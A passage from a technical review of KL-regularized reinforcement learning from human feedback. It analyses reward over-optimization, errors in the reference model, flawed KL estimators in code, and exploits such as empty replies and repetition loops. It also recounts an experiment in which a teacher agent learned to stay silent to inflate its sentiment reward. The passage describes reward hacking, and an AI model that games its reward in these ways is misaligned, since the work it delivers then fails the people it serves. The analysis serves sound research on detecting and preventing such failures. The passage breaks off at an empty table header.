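The theorem doesn't require the reference to be wrong, so it can also apply when q = h. For it to apply then, the reward must be heavy-tailed over what people write. If the extreme scores fall only on things people never write, a perfect reference would rule them out, so the error would be in q.

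The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find one, and the authors think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, can't be heavy-tailed.

To see whether actual reward models have heavy-tailed scores, the group scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and with the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2-chat. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but they can't prove it, because samples this size give little evidence about the far tail.

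A reward can still fail when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value V keeps rising as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, but they doubt that real errors are independent. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every V, with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is always zero elsewhere. Almost all the very high scores then come from outputs with V between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, so selecting harder for the score never raises the average V above 1.

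### Over-optimization curves

The best-known evidence of reward error comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. The gold reward at first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell as optimization against the proxy continued (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). Researchers call this fall over-optimization.

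Dai and colleagues saw a milder version of this with GPT-4o as the judge. A policy trained without a KL penalty beat its starting model in 51% of comparisons after 79 training steps but only 47% after 158, although its proxy reward kept rising.

These curves show that the proxy reward was wrong, but not whether the reference was wrong too, because they plot the gold score against distance from q, and nobody measured distance from actual human behavior. A falling curve could come from padded but human-like answers or from junk to which q gives too much probability.

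Later work has weakened the case for treating the curve as a fixed law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar failures in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, though each round helps less. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that has no reference policy and found severe over-optimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, at divergences that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters tolerated. A divergence, measured in nats, that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

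Aouad's group asked how large a budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root appears because the best of n normal draws is about √(2·ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The number of comparisons matters because they carry information only about the responses they include. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 1,000 prompts and up to 300 comparisons per prompt, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

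With 300 relevant comparisons, the second term in the bound is ln 601, or about 6.4 nats, and a larger budget can't raise the limit. This is useful for setting a budget when the concern is a wrong reward, but it doesn't account for errors in q. If q wrongly produces certain outputs once in ten thousand tries, a budget of 6.4 nats is enough for the policy to produce them three quarters of the time.

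### What a support test can detect

Dai and colleagues examined where the proxy reward goes wrong. They trained a language model on the same responses used to train the reward model. They call a response supported if this language model assigns each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, which was 10⁻⁴ in their training runs. They collected responses from a reinforcement learning run, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same response higher.

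The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%. Agreement was higher on supported responses in all three runs, by 9 to 18 points. Timing may explain some of the gap, because unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had spent longer exploiting the proxy.

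This is good evidence that the reward model is less reliable away from its training data. It doesn't show whether supported or unsupported responses are human, because the test never compares q with h.

Overweighted outputs can pass the test easily. Suppose a language model gives an opening question mark a probability of 1 in 5,000 and each later one a high probability, so that the whole row has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Every token clears the threshold, so the row counts as supported, even though people send it only once in a billion replies. The test's language model is also an imperfect imitator and may have the same leaks as q. A sensible human answer can also fail the test because it contains one surprising name. Support in this sense can still be useful as a constraint on the policy, but such a constraint is a way to repair the problem rather than diagnose it.

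### When the penalty isn't what it seems

A run can also go wrong because the code measures or applies the penalty incorrectly, and this can look just like a bad reference policy.

Training programs estimate the divergence from samples. The plain estimate is the mean of ln(π/q) over the samples, which is correct on average but sometimes negative. A popular alternative adds q/π − 1 to each term, which prevents negative values. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists both as unbiased.

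The alternative can be erratic in practice. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The plain estimate averaged 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when it used one sample per prompt. The alternative averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model rarely wrote negative reviews that were still likely under the reference, so q/π was enormous whenever one appeared. Computing the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each step also gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

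An error of half a nat rarely explains an exploit by itself, because making a one-in-ten-thousand output certain takes 9.2 nats. But it makes published curves harder to compare. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against saved KL values, some of them negative, and warns against treating the KL values as raw measurements because their original processing is not fully known.

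Errors in the gradient, which determines how training changes the policy, are more serious. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating the plain estimate as part of the training loss gives a gradient that averages to zero. The log then shows a KL penalty, but the penalty only adds noise to the policy's updates. Differentiating the alternative estimate does restrain the policy, but for a single choice it minimizes KL(q||π) instead of KL(π||q).

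That reversal changes the penalty for exploiting an error in q. Under the intended penalty, a policy that devotes 90% of its behavior to a leaked output has a divergence of 8.0 nats if q's probability for that output is 10⁻⁴ and 18.3 nats if it is 10⁻⁹. Under the reversed penalty, the divergence is 2.3 nats in both cases, because the average is over q's outputs, which almost never include the leak. Even for an act that humans would never take, it would be only 2.3 nats, so a perfect reference would barely help. These figures are only a guide for long texts, since Tang and Munos show that the usual code also omits each token's effect on the divergence of later ones.

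Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these choices by training seven- and eight-billion-parameter models on math problems. Subtracting the plain estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, and those runs were stable. Putting the plain estimate in the loss made training unstable, and subtracting the alternative from the reward made it collapse. Putting the alternative in the loss, which is common in reasoning training, was stable despite its bias. But the reward was based on checking answers against the correct ones, so this stability is little evidence of whether a policy would exploit q's errors under a faulty reward.

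Rounding adds a smaller error. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that this error can dominate the computed divergence and its gradient when π and q are almost identical, as they are when training starts. Amos did not measure the effect on large training runs. Rounding is unlikely to matter for a policy that is already nine nats away from q.

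A simple check is to set the reward to zero and see whether the penalty pulls an altered policy back toward the reference policy q. In a small test of this kind by Tang and Munos, the policy drifted further from q under the version of the penalty whose gradient averages zero.

### Measurements that separate the cases

Once the penalty works as intended, the most direct test is to compare how often the suspicious behavior appears in samples from the human model q and in human replies to the same kind of prompt. The optimizer's output already shows which behavior to count. A reply with a probability of one in ten thousand under q should appear about ten times in 100,000 samples. If it appears in none of 100,000 human replies, q almost certainly overweights it. If it is equally common in both, q is accurate about that behavior, and the fault lies in the reward, the budget or the choice of people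 to imitate.

For behavior too rare or too varied to count, a second human model can help. It should be trained independently, on different human text and preferably with a different tokenizer and architecture. If it gives the policy's outputs far less probability than q does, q probably overweights them. This gap should be compared with the gap on human text that neither model has seen, since one model may be better than the other overall. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that q is accurate, because most language models train on similar web text and can share errors.

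A classifier avoids the need for a second language model. If it is trained on equal numbers of policy and human outputs for the same prompts, its ideal log-odds for any output are ln(π/h). Their average over the policy's outputs is KL(π||h), and subtracting the measured KL(π||q) gives the part that the penalty misses. For the question marks, that part would be 11.5 nats. A real classifier's estimate would be much lower, because 100,000 human replies can't support a lower bound on KL(π||h) much above 10.4 nats. That is still more than the measured KL(π||q) of 9.2 nats, which is enough to show that q is wrong.

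Human judges can also tell the two errors apart if they are asked the right questions. Asking which reply is better tests the reward, and asking whether a person would send this reply in this context tests the reference. The answers can differ. For example, labelers usually preferred the summaries from Stiennon's model to human-written ones, but that doesn't show whether a person would have written them. Bad replies that a person might plausibly send suggest an error in the reward. Bad replies that don't seem human but are fairly likely under q suggest errors in both.

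The divergence should be a total for the whole output, not an average per token. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to ten nats over 500 tokens. Even the total can mislead when averaged over many outputs. If a policy sends question marks in one reply out of ten and otherwise follows q, its average divergence is 0.6 nats, but ln(π/q) for each question-mark reply is 6.9. Sorting outputs by ln(π/q) and reading those with the highest values would find the question marks quickly.

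## Empty, copied and repeated text

The row of question marks was an invented example. Real language models have simpler faults. They give too much probability to an empty reply, a copy of the prompt, and one sentence repeated until the text reaches its length limit.

These outputs are easy for an optimizer to exploit because there are so few of them. A prompt has only one empty reply and one verbatim copy, so a policy that produces either avoids the extra divergence of concentrating on one string among many that share the leaked probability.

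### The most probable output is often empty

The mode of a model is its single most probable output, and it may look nothing like what the model usually produces. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A hundred flips usually produce about 60 heads, but the most probable single sequence is all heads, because changing any tail to a head makes a sequence more probable. That sequence comes up about once in 10²² sets of a hundred flips.

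A language model can produce far too many texts to check each one, but a search can still find the most probable text, called the mode, because adding a token can never raise a text's probability. Once the search has found one complete output, it can abandon every unfinished text that is already less probable. Stahlberg and Byrne did this in 2019 with an English-to-German translation model. According to Yoshida, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of their test sentences.

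Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the search to models with seven billion parameters. They examined a Chinese-to-English translator, a GPT-2 model that writes the last sentence of a five-sentence story, the general-purpose model LLaMA-7B, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The three LLaMA models received 1,000 instructions.

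| Model | Inputs whose mode is empty | Average probability of an empty output | KL price, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 57.7% | – | – |
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.9 |

The averages are geometric means, so their logarithms give the average price over all inputs.

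LLaMA-7B returns an empty reply only about once in 9,000 tries, even though an empty reply is the most likely single reply to seven prompts in ten. Guanaco, which is fine-tuned on instructions, returns one 44 times less often. But the KL divergence needed to always return an empty reply grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so this adds just 3.8 nats. Ziegler's group allowed ten nats in one of its style tasks. If every prompt required the average KL divergence, ten nats would let a policy return nothing every time with LLaMA as the reference, and about 81% of the time with Guanaco.

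All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current reference policy may return empty replies much less often. Each tenfold reduction in the rate would add 2.3 nats to the penalty for an empty reply.

The share of inputs with an empty mode is a poor guide to the penalty for producing empty text, because the penalty depends on the output's probability rather than its rank. As sentences get longer, the translator's mode is empty more often, yet the probability of an empty output falls. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to the number of good translations, which grows so quickly with length that each one loses probability faster than the empty output does. On long sentences, an empty translation is therefore more likely to be the mode but also carries a larger penalty.

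The LLaMA models had other bad modes. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was the placeholder `<nooutput>`. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. When LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a request for a single fact, which leaves few ways to answer correctly.

For the translator and the story model, ruling out empty outputs did not make the search turup more junk. When the researchers fixed the output length, trying lengths up to 12 tokens, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as the length left room for a full sentence. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translator's most probable output overall was empty, but its most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

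### A perfect model can have a bad mode

Stahlberg and Byrne took their result as evidence of serious model error. Yoshida and colleagues argue that it could occur without such error, because even a model that matches its training distribution exactly can have a terrible most likely output.

Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. Someone corrupts the data by replacing a fraction ε of the abstracts in it, each with one of ten bad outputs chosen at random. Each good abstract then has probability (1−ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad output has probability ε/10. The bad outputs become the most probable when ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is corrupt, a model that fits the data perfectly gives its highest probability to bad outputs, although anyone sampling from it would see one only once in a trillion tries. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the bad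 outputs become the most probable only when more than a third of the data is corrupt.

The argument is correct, and it undermines the use of modes as a test of model quality. It is less informative about what an optimizer can exploit, because a KL penalty depends mainly on the corruption rate. At a corruption rate of one in a trillion, a policy that picked uniformly among the ten bad outputs would diverge from q by 27.6 nats, and one that always produced the same bad output would diverge by 29.9. Both figures are well below the 69.3 nats for always producing one particular good abstract, but they exceed all the budgets discussed so far.

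Real corruption rates can be much higher. Yoshida examined Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation models. In the German-English part, 0.39% of the 1.9 million pairs have German text on one side and nothing on the other. A policy that always returned empty translations would have a KL divergence of 5.5 nats from a model that reproduced this data perfectly. Such data also contains copies. Ott and colleagues, whose work Yoshida summarizes, found that when 1% of the training examples simply repeated the source sentence, translation quality dropped noticeably under a wide search for high-probability outputs. At that rate, a policy that always copied the source would have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

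### Is the fault in the model or in its data?

Splitting ln(q/h) into ln(q/d) and ln(d/h) helps locate the fault, which in Europarl is in the data. Professional translators presumably don't leave full German sentences untranslated, so the blanks probably come from how the collection was put together. If translators leave fewer than one in a million sentences blank, d overstates the human rate by at least 8.3 nats, and better training would only reproduce the blanks more faithfully.

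The story model made a genuine error. It gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in ten thousand, even though its fine-tuning data was much cleaner. Yoshida and colleagues think fine-tuning didn't completely overwrite what the original GPT-2 had learned about where documents end. Alpaca and Guanaco probably have the same problem, since their fine-tuning examples always included a full response. LLaMA-7B is harder to judge because nobody had trained it to answer instructions, and it isn't clear what people would write after an instruction on a web page.

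Yoshida gives a good reason to doubt that deleting the blank examples from the training data would be enough. Europarl also contains truncated translations, such as a full German clause paired with just "And". Someone who had seen those would hardly bet $1,000 to win $1 that new data contained no blanks. A model that has seen many early endings is likewise generalizing sensibly when it keeps some probability on a blank. Shi and colleagues tested a related idea by giving a translation model a different end marker for each position, so that it couldn't apply what it learned about late endings to the first position. Yoshida reports that wide searches then produced empty translations much less often.

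### How repetition reinforces itself

Unlike an empty reply, a loop develops over time. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that when GPT-2 repeated text, each repetition made the next more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*.

Researchers trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. They then took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, repeated each sentence up to 100 times, and recorded the model's probability for every token. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". With one earlier copy in the context, more than 90% of tokens had a higher probability than in the first copy. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, an effect called self-reinforcement,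 and then leveled off.

One of the three sources consisted of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and self-reinforcement appeared even there. It was stronger for ordinary sentences, which start out more probable. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it tends to produce the kind of sentence that reinforces itself most, which helps explain why loops are common under it.

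The effect persists in later models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by repeating sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia up to 200 times. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds (natural log) of the token that continues the loop ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B (odds of about 400 to 1) to 18 for Gemma-2-9B (about 66 million to 1). Most of the rise came in the first few repetitions.

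Once a loop has started, the text that would continue it is fixed, so the chance that it survives another m copies can be calculated without sampling. It is the product of the model's probabilities for every token in those copies. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates entering a loop from staying in one. It bounds the chance of badly repetitive text by the chance of entering a loop multiplied by pⁿ, where p is the highest chance of staying for one more step and n is the number of steps required. A small change in the chance of staying therefore has a large effect on long loops.

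### What a loop costs the policy

A policy that is certain to stay in a loop adds ln(1/q) to its divergence at every token. If the log-odds of q are L, this equals ln(1 + e^(−L)), or about 0.0025 nats at L = 6. Once the policy is inside the loop, a thousand tokens of repetition would add about 2.5 nats at L = 6 and less than 0.0001 nats at L = 18.

These figures use medians, which don't reflect the few uncertain positions that can account for most of the risk of escape. A single different token is enough to break a copy. Chen and Wang also give the median chance of escape per copy after 200 repetitions. Of the eleven models, Llama-3.2-3B had the highest, about 10%, and Qwen3-8B the lowest, 0.016%. If the repeated sentence is 25 tokens long, a thousand tokens contain 40 copies, so staying in the loop would take 4.2 nats with Llama-3.2-3B as the reference and 0.006 with Qwen3-8B. The median-based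 figure of 2.5 nats for the Llama model was somewhat too low, but the conclusion holds.

People would be a much stricter reference. If each repeated sentence had the 0.02% probability found in Wikitext-103, 40 repeats would take about 340 nats. The real figure is surely lower, because someone who has repeated a sentence ten times, in a song or a protest chant, is quite likely to do it again, but it could still be far above 4 nats.

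The early repetitions are the least probable. Chen and Wang calculated the chance that a loop with three copies already in place would last to the end of the test under top-p sampling, a common rule that, at their setting of 0.9, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. The average chance was 70% for Qwen3-8B but only 0.1% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma nevertheless had the highest log-odds after 200 repetitions, so its loops are hard to establish but almost impossible to leave once established.

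Top-p can also remove every continuation that leaves the loop. Under this setting, the loop was the only possible continuation during the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of the test passages, depending on the model. If developers computed the penalty from a truncated reference policy, it would therefore be zero for staying in such a loop and infinite for leaving it.

None of this includes the KL divergence from entering the loop. The simplest way to include it is to count complete loops in ordinary samples from q. Chen and Wang asked models for structured outputs such as JSON records, tables and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 1 without truncation, where samples follow q exactly, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 24 of 360 outputs (6.7%). This gives a KL divergence of 2.7 nats for entering the loop and continuing to the limit. The average over prompts would be higher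 if some prompts lead to loops much more often than others.

Llama-3.1-8B had no such loops in 360 outputs, so its rate is probably below 0.8%, and the KL divergence needed to make it always loop is probably above 4.8 nats. On another set of prompts, the larger Qwen3.6-35B looped once in 200 outputs, which suggests roughly 5.3 nats, though a single loop is very weak evidence. In these tests at least, looping requires less KL divergence than an empty reply did for any of the LLaMA models.

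### Why models repeat themselves

Researchers have proposed several causes. They compete less than they seem to, because they answer different questions.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute repetitive output to the training data. They sorted each of five text collections by how often two-word sequences recurred, divided it into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the instruction data used for Alpaca, which contains little repetition, cut the share of repeated two-word sequences in its output from 48% to 15%. Fine-tuning it on more repetitive Wikipedia-based instructions raised the share to 54%.

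In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters. Beyond that size the gains shrank, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

This is strong evidence that the data matters, but the tenfold amplification isn't an estimate of q/h. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which turns a slight preference for repetition into a certainty. Samples from q would have contained less repetition.

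Other researchers look for the mechanism inside the network. Chen and Wang note that the usual explanation for self-reinforcement is induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to remove loops by editing a few components of Google's Gemma 4 models, which loop on requests for long factual lists. The smallest model looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, it got most of the first 47 right and then filled much of the rest of the list with "Volans".

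Reversing the sign of one neuron in that model removed the loops on the prompts used to find it. On new prompts, edits to four Gemma models cut the number of loops from 46 in 384 outputs to 12. That is a large reduction for such small edits, but it doesn't identify a general loop circuit. The components that seemed most important varied between loops, and in the 26-billion-parameter model, a comparison with random edits of the same size gave no clear evidence that the chosen edits were more effective.

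A network's ability to copy doesn't by itself explain why it gets stuck repeating text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) point to errors in learning. They tested reasoning models on competition math problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4%. A perfect imitator would have looped as rarely as QwQ-32B. The smaller model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

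In their explanation, the teacher takes a correct next step with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier step with probability 0.3. The student easily learns to go back, but can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct. Maximum-likelihood training therefore spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each step 0.14. Going back keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most probable choice, so greedy decoding selects it every time. The constellation list fits this explanation, since a model that can't recall the next name can still easily repeat one.

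In this example, the student and teacher both assign a probability of 0.3 to going back, so the student hasn't overestimated it. The loops come from greedy decoding, which a KL penalty doesn't use. But the error also affects ordinary samples. Pipis and colleagues built the example as a task in which a small model has to find its way through a graph. In a version that let the walk try wrong paths, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. A model that rarely finds the way forward has more chances to go back, so its complete outputs contain more repetition than the teacher's even when each decision to go back has the right probability.

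A different kind of error appeared in a version where all five paths were equally good choices. The model slightly favored some paths over others and continued to favor them on later visits. Under greedy decoding, its top choice stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits, so it tended to retry a path that had already failed.

Compressing a model can make repetition worse. Lee and colleagues removed parts of a Llama model to make it smaller, then fine-tuned it to recover its abilities. The share of badly repetitive outputs under top-p sampling rose from 5.9% to 12.4% or 15.4%, depending on which parts they removed. They warn that this can happen while accuracy and average prediction quality hardly change. One would expect this of an error that barely affects the training loss.

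### Is the fifty-first repetition an error?

If a text has already repeated a sentence 50 times, the best prediction is probably that it will do so again. Hardly anyone writes the same sentence 50 times by accident. The text is more likely a chant, test data, or a faulty web page, all of which tend to keep repeating. On this view, self-reinforcement is good prediction, not an error in the human model.

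An experiment by Pipis and colleagues shows how little data it takes to justify such a prediction. In their graph task, they replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth endlessly between the start and the first junction. Each round trip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in an endless walk, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the walk is endless by about 4.8. The odds begin at 1 to 999, reach 2.5 to 1 after five round trips, and exceed 6,000 to 1 after ten. The trained model behaved in much the same way: its probability of going back approached 1 as the loop continued. When the training data contained no endless walks, that probability stayed roughly constant.

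Some of the increase that Xu and colleagues measured is surely justified. They always gave the model the beginning of the repeated sentence, and a person who read "I love oranges. I love" would also think "oranges" was more likely to come next. A reference policy that ruled out repetition would be wrong about people who have been asked to copy something. Chen and Wang's two main test models completed more than 90% of verbatim copying tasks, and a strong penalty on repeated passages cut this to about 10%.

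So the objection is largely right, and it helps locate the error. For a whole text, ln(q/h) is the sum of its values at each token. If q predicts the later repetitions correctly, those terms are close to zero, and the error must come from the first few repetitions, where q is more likely than a person to start a loop. If q overweighted a loop as much as it did the question marks, the penalty would be too small by the same 11.5 nats, all from those first few repetitions, however long the loop lasted.

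Lee and colleagues found some direct evidence that the entrance to a loop matters. In outputs that had become repetitive, they went back to where the loop began, replaced two tokens with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling. The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding would have reproduced the same loop if nothing had changed, whereas resampling alone would have avoided many of the loops.

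Predicting a fifty-first repetition is defensible, but people who copy a line on purpose usually stop at some point. After 200 repetitions, Qwen3-8B's chance of leaving the loop was 0.016% per copy, and at that rate it would continue for an average of about 6,000 more copies. Some faulty web pages may repeat text that many times, but a person answering a question does not. q can therefore fit its training data accurately and still be a poor model of the people it is supposed to represent.

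Correct predictions inside the loop don't protect against an optimizer either, since they are the reason that a long loop is cheap.

### Likely text and rewarded text

A KL penalty gives the trained policy no reason to produce empty replies or loops more often than q does, even though they are so probable under q. A policy that copies q exactly has zero divergence, and if every output had the same reward, the optimum q(y)·exp(r/λ)/Z would be q. With LLaMA-7B as the reference, that policy would still produce about one empty reply in 9,000.

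For the headline, the translator gave an empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700 and the good 12-token sentence a probability of about 1 in 15,000. A policy that always returned nothing would therefore have a KL divergence of 7.9 nats from q, and one that always returned that exact sentence would have a divergence of 9.6. The empty output has the lower divergence only because the alternative is a single exact sentence, which no sensible reward would require. A policy that varies its translations as q does has a divergence of zero, and nearly all of its translations contain words.

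If the reward were ln q itself, training would favor the mode, which is the most probable output under q. The optimal policy would be proportional to q raised to the power 1 + 1/λ, which concentrates on the mode as λ shrinks. The same thing can happen if a program mistakenly omits the −ln π part of the KL penalty. With a constant reward, the best policy would then be to always produce the mode.

Yoshida sketches how a bad mode can survive training on human ratings. Suppose a request for a sonnet has 2¹⁰⁰ good answers, and the ideal policy is q restricted to answers that get the top rating. The reply "I can't." could still be the mode of that policy if q has a small chance of producing it and a rater has a small chance of giving it top marks by mistake. If each chance is one in a million and most other answers deserve top marks, the reply appears about once in a trillion tries, which is too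 rarely for anyone to see it but still more often than any other single answer.

Such outputs become common when the reward favors them. At λ = 0.1, empty replies become the majority if they score at least 0.91 points higher than other replies with LLaMA-7B as the reference, or 1.29 points higher with Guanaco. The threshold for the loops in Qwen3-4B's structured outputs is 0.26 points, which falls to 0.0026 at DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001. These thresholds assume that each kind of output has a single reward and that rare and common prompts behave alike.

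A similar divergence could also produce an improvement. Yoshida and colleagues describe a set of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A model that matches these stories produces a flawless one about once in 38,000 tries, so a policy that always writes flawless stories diverges from it by 10.5 nats. That is slightly less than the divergence from Alpaca of a policy that always returns nothing. The penalty is nearly the same in both cases, so which change the policy learns depends on the reward.

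A reward for length would favor loops. In ordinary text, q gives a substantial probability to stopping whenever the answer seems complete, so a policy that keeps going incurs a penalty each time. Inside a loop, q gives a low probability to anything except another repetition, including stopping, so continuing incurs little penalty. Reward models often overrate length, so this is plausible, although labelers who saw a few loops would probably rate them poorly, which would train the reward model to score them lower. Empty replies would need a reward that favors silence, as in the case of a simulated teacher that learned to say nothing to its student.

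## An experiment in which a regularized agent learned to say nothing

The silent teacher comes from the only language-model experiment in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which Cohen and colleagues released in October 2024 and published in 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They tested whether a KL budget would keep an agent's behavior human-like when its reward was only loosely tied to what anyone would want.

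### A teacher rewarded for cheerful replies

Each episode is a transcript in which a teacher and a student take turns. The agent writes the teacher's lines, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, writes the student's. A small sentiment classifier scores each completed student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the reference policy q for the agent's lines.

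A student who sounds happy in an ordinary conversation has probably been helped, so the reward is reasonable when the agent behaves much as Mixtral usually does. But the agent receives an undiscounted reward for every reply, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The total reward therefore depends heavily on how many replies fit into the transcript.

Suppose 200 tokens remain after the opening lines, and the line breaks and speaker labels for one exchange take ten tokens. If exchanges have an ordinary length of 50 tokens, there is room for four replies, worth at most 4 points in total. If neither side writes anything, there is room for 20 replies, worth half a point each, or 10 points in total. To match that with perfectly cheerful students, the agent would have to fit each exchange into 20 tokens, leaving ten for what the two of them say.

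The group first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. The invented numbers above illustrate a possible reason. If silence gains 6 points and requires 10 nats, it is worthwhile at any coefficient below 0.6. Ziegler's group used much smaller coefficients, 0.03 and 0.1, for summarization.

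They switched to a budget for the whole episode and built it into the policy. At each of the teacher's tokens, a single trained layer takes Mixtral's internal activations and outputs changes to Mixtral's next-token probabilities, along with the fraction of the remaining budget to use on that token. The program mixes the changed distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that share of the budget, or comes as close as it can. After the agent picks a token, the program subtracts ln(π/q) for that token from the budget.

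The team trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. Each run lasted six million tokens, and the budget rose from zero to its full value over the first three million. One of the 10-nat agents earned much less reward than the others, and the team discarded it as insufficiently optimized. Discarding it is reasonable if the question is what a capable optimizer can do within 10 nats, but the remaining runs can't show how reliably training finds the exploit.

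### A large divergence at the start and little afterward

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. Early in the conversation, the agent chooses a few tokens to which Mixtral assigns low probability, leaving the teacher's line blank. Blank lines then become the likely continuation, so the agent can keep producing them with little further divergence. The student's lines become blank too. Repeated text reinforces itself in the same way, but here the repeated passage is two speaker labels with nothing after them.

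The agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines, and again it incurred the divergence essentially once. In the invented example, this would save two tokens per exchange, which would make room for 25 empty replies instead of 20 and raise the total from 10 points to 12.5.

The 10-nat agents used almost their whole budget on the same move but had less success. The budget was too small for the change of spacing, and they couldn't make sure that the replies stayed empty. The group printed the first transcripts they looked at, and in these some text also continues past an end-of-document marker into unusual characters.

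The timing of the divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent's default was to use its budget early. Before training, the extra output is set so that the agent aims to use one sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token. Training can change this fraction, but a policy that kept it would aim to use 95% of its budget within the teacher's first 48 tokens, whatever its goal.

An agent with almost no budget left for departing from Mixtral's probabilities has to follow them closely, so if the teacher's lines stay blank, that is because Mixtral predicts more blanks.

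Results from longer episodes support this reading. The researchers trained the agents for another three million tokens on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty, although a lower average might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral. The extra training may account for some of that increase. But an agent with 20 nats over 512 tokens was silent more often than one with 10 nats over 256, even though both have the same average divergence, about 0.04 nats per token. The researchers advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

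To check whether the teaching had become worse, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
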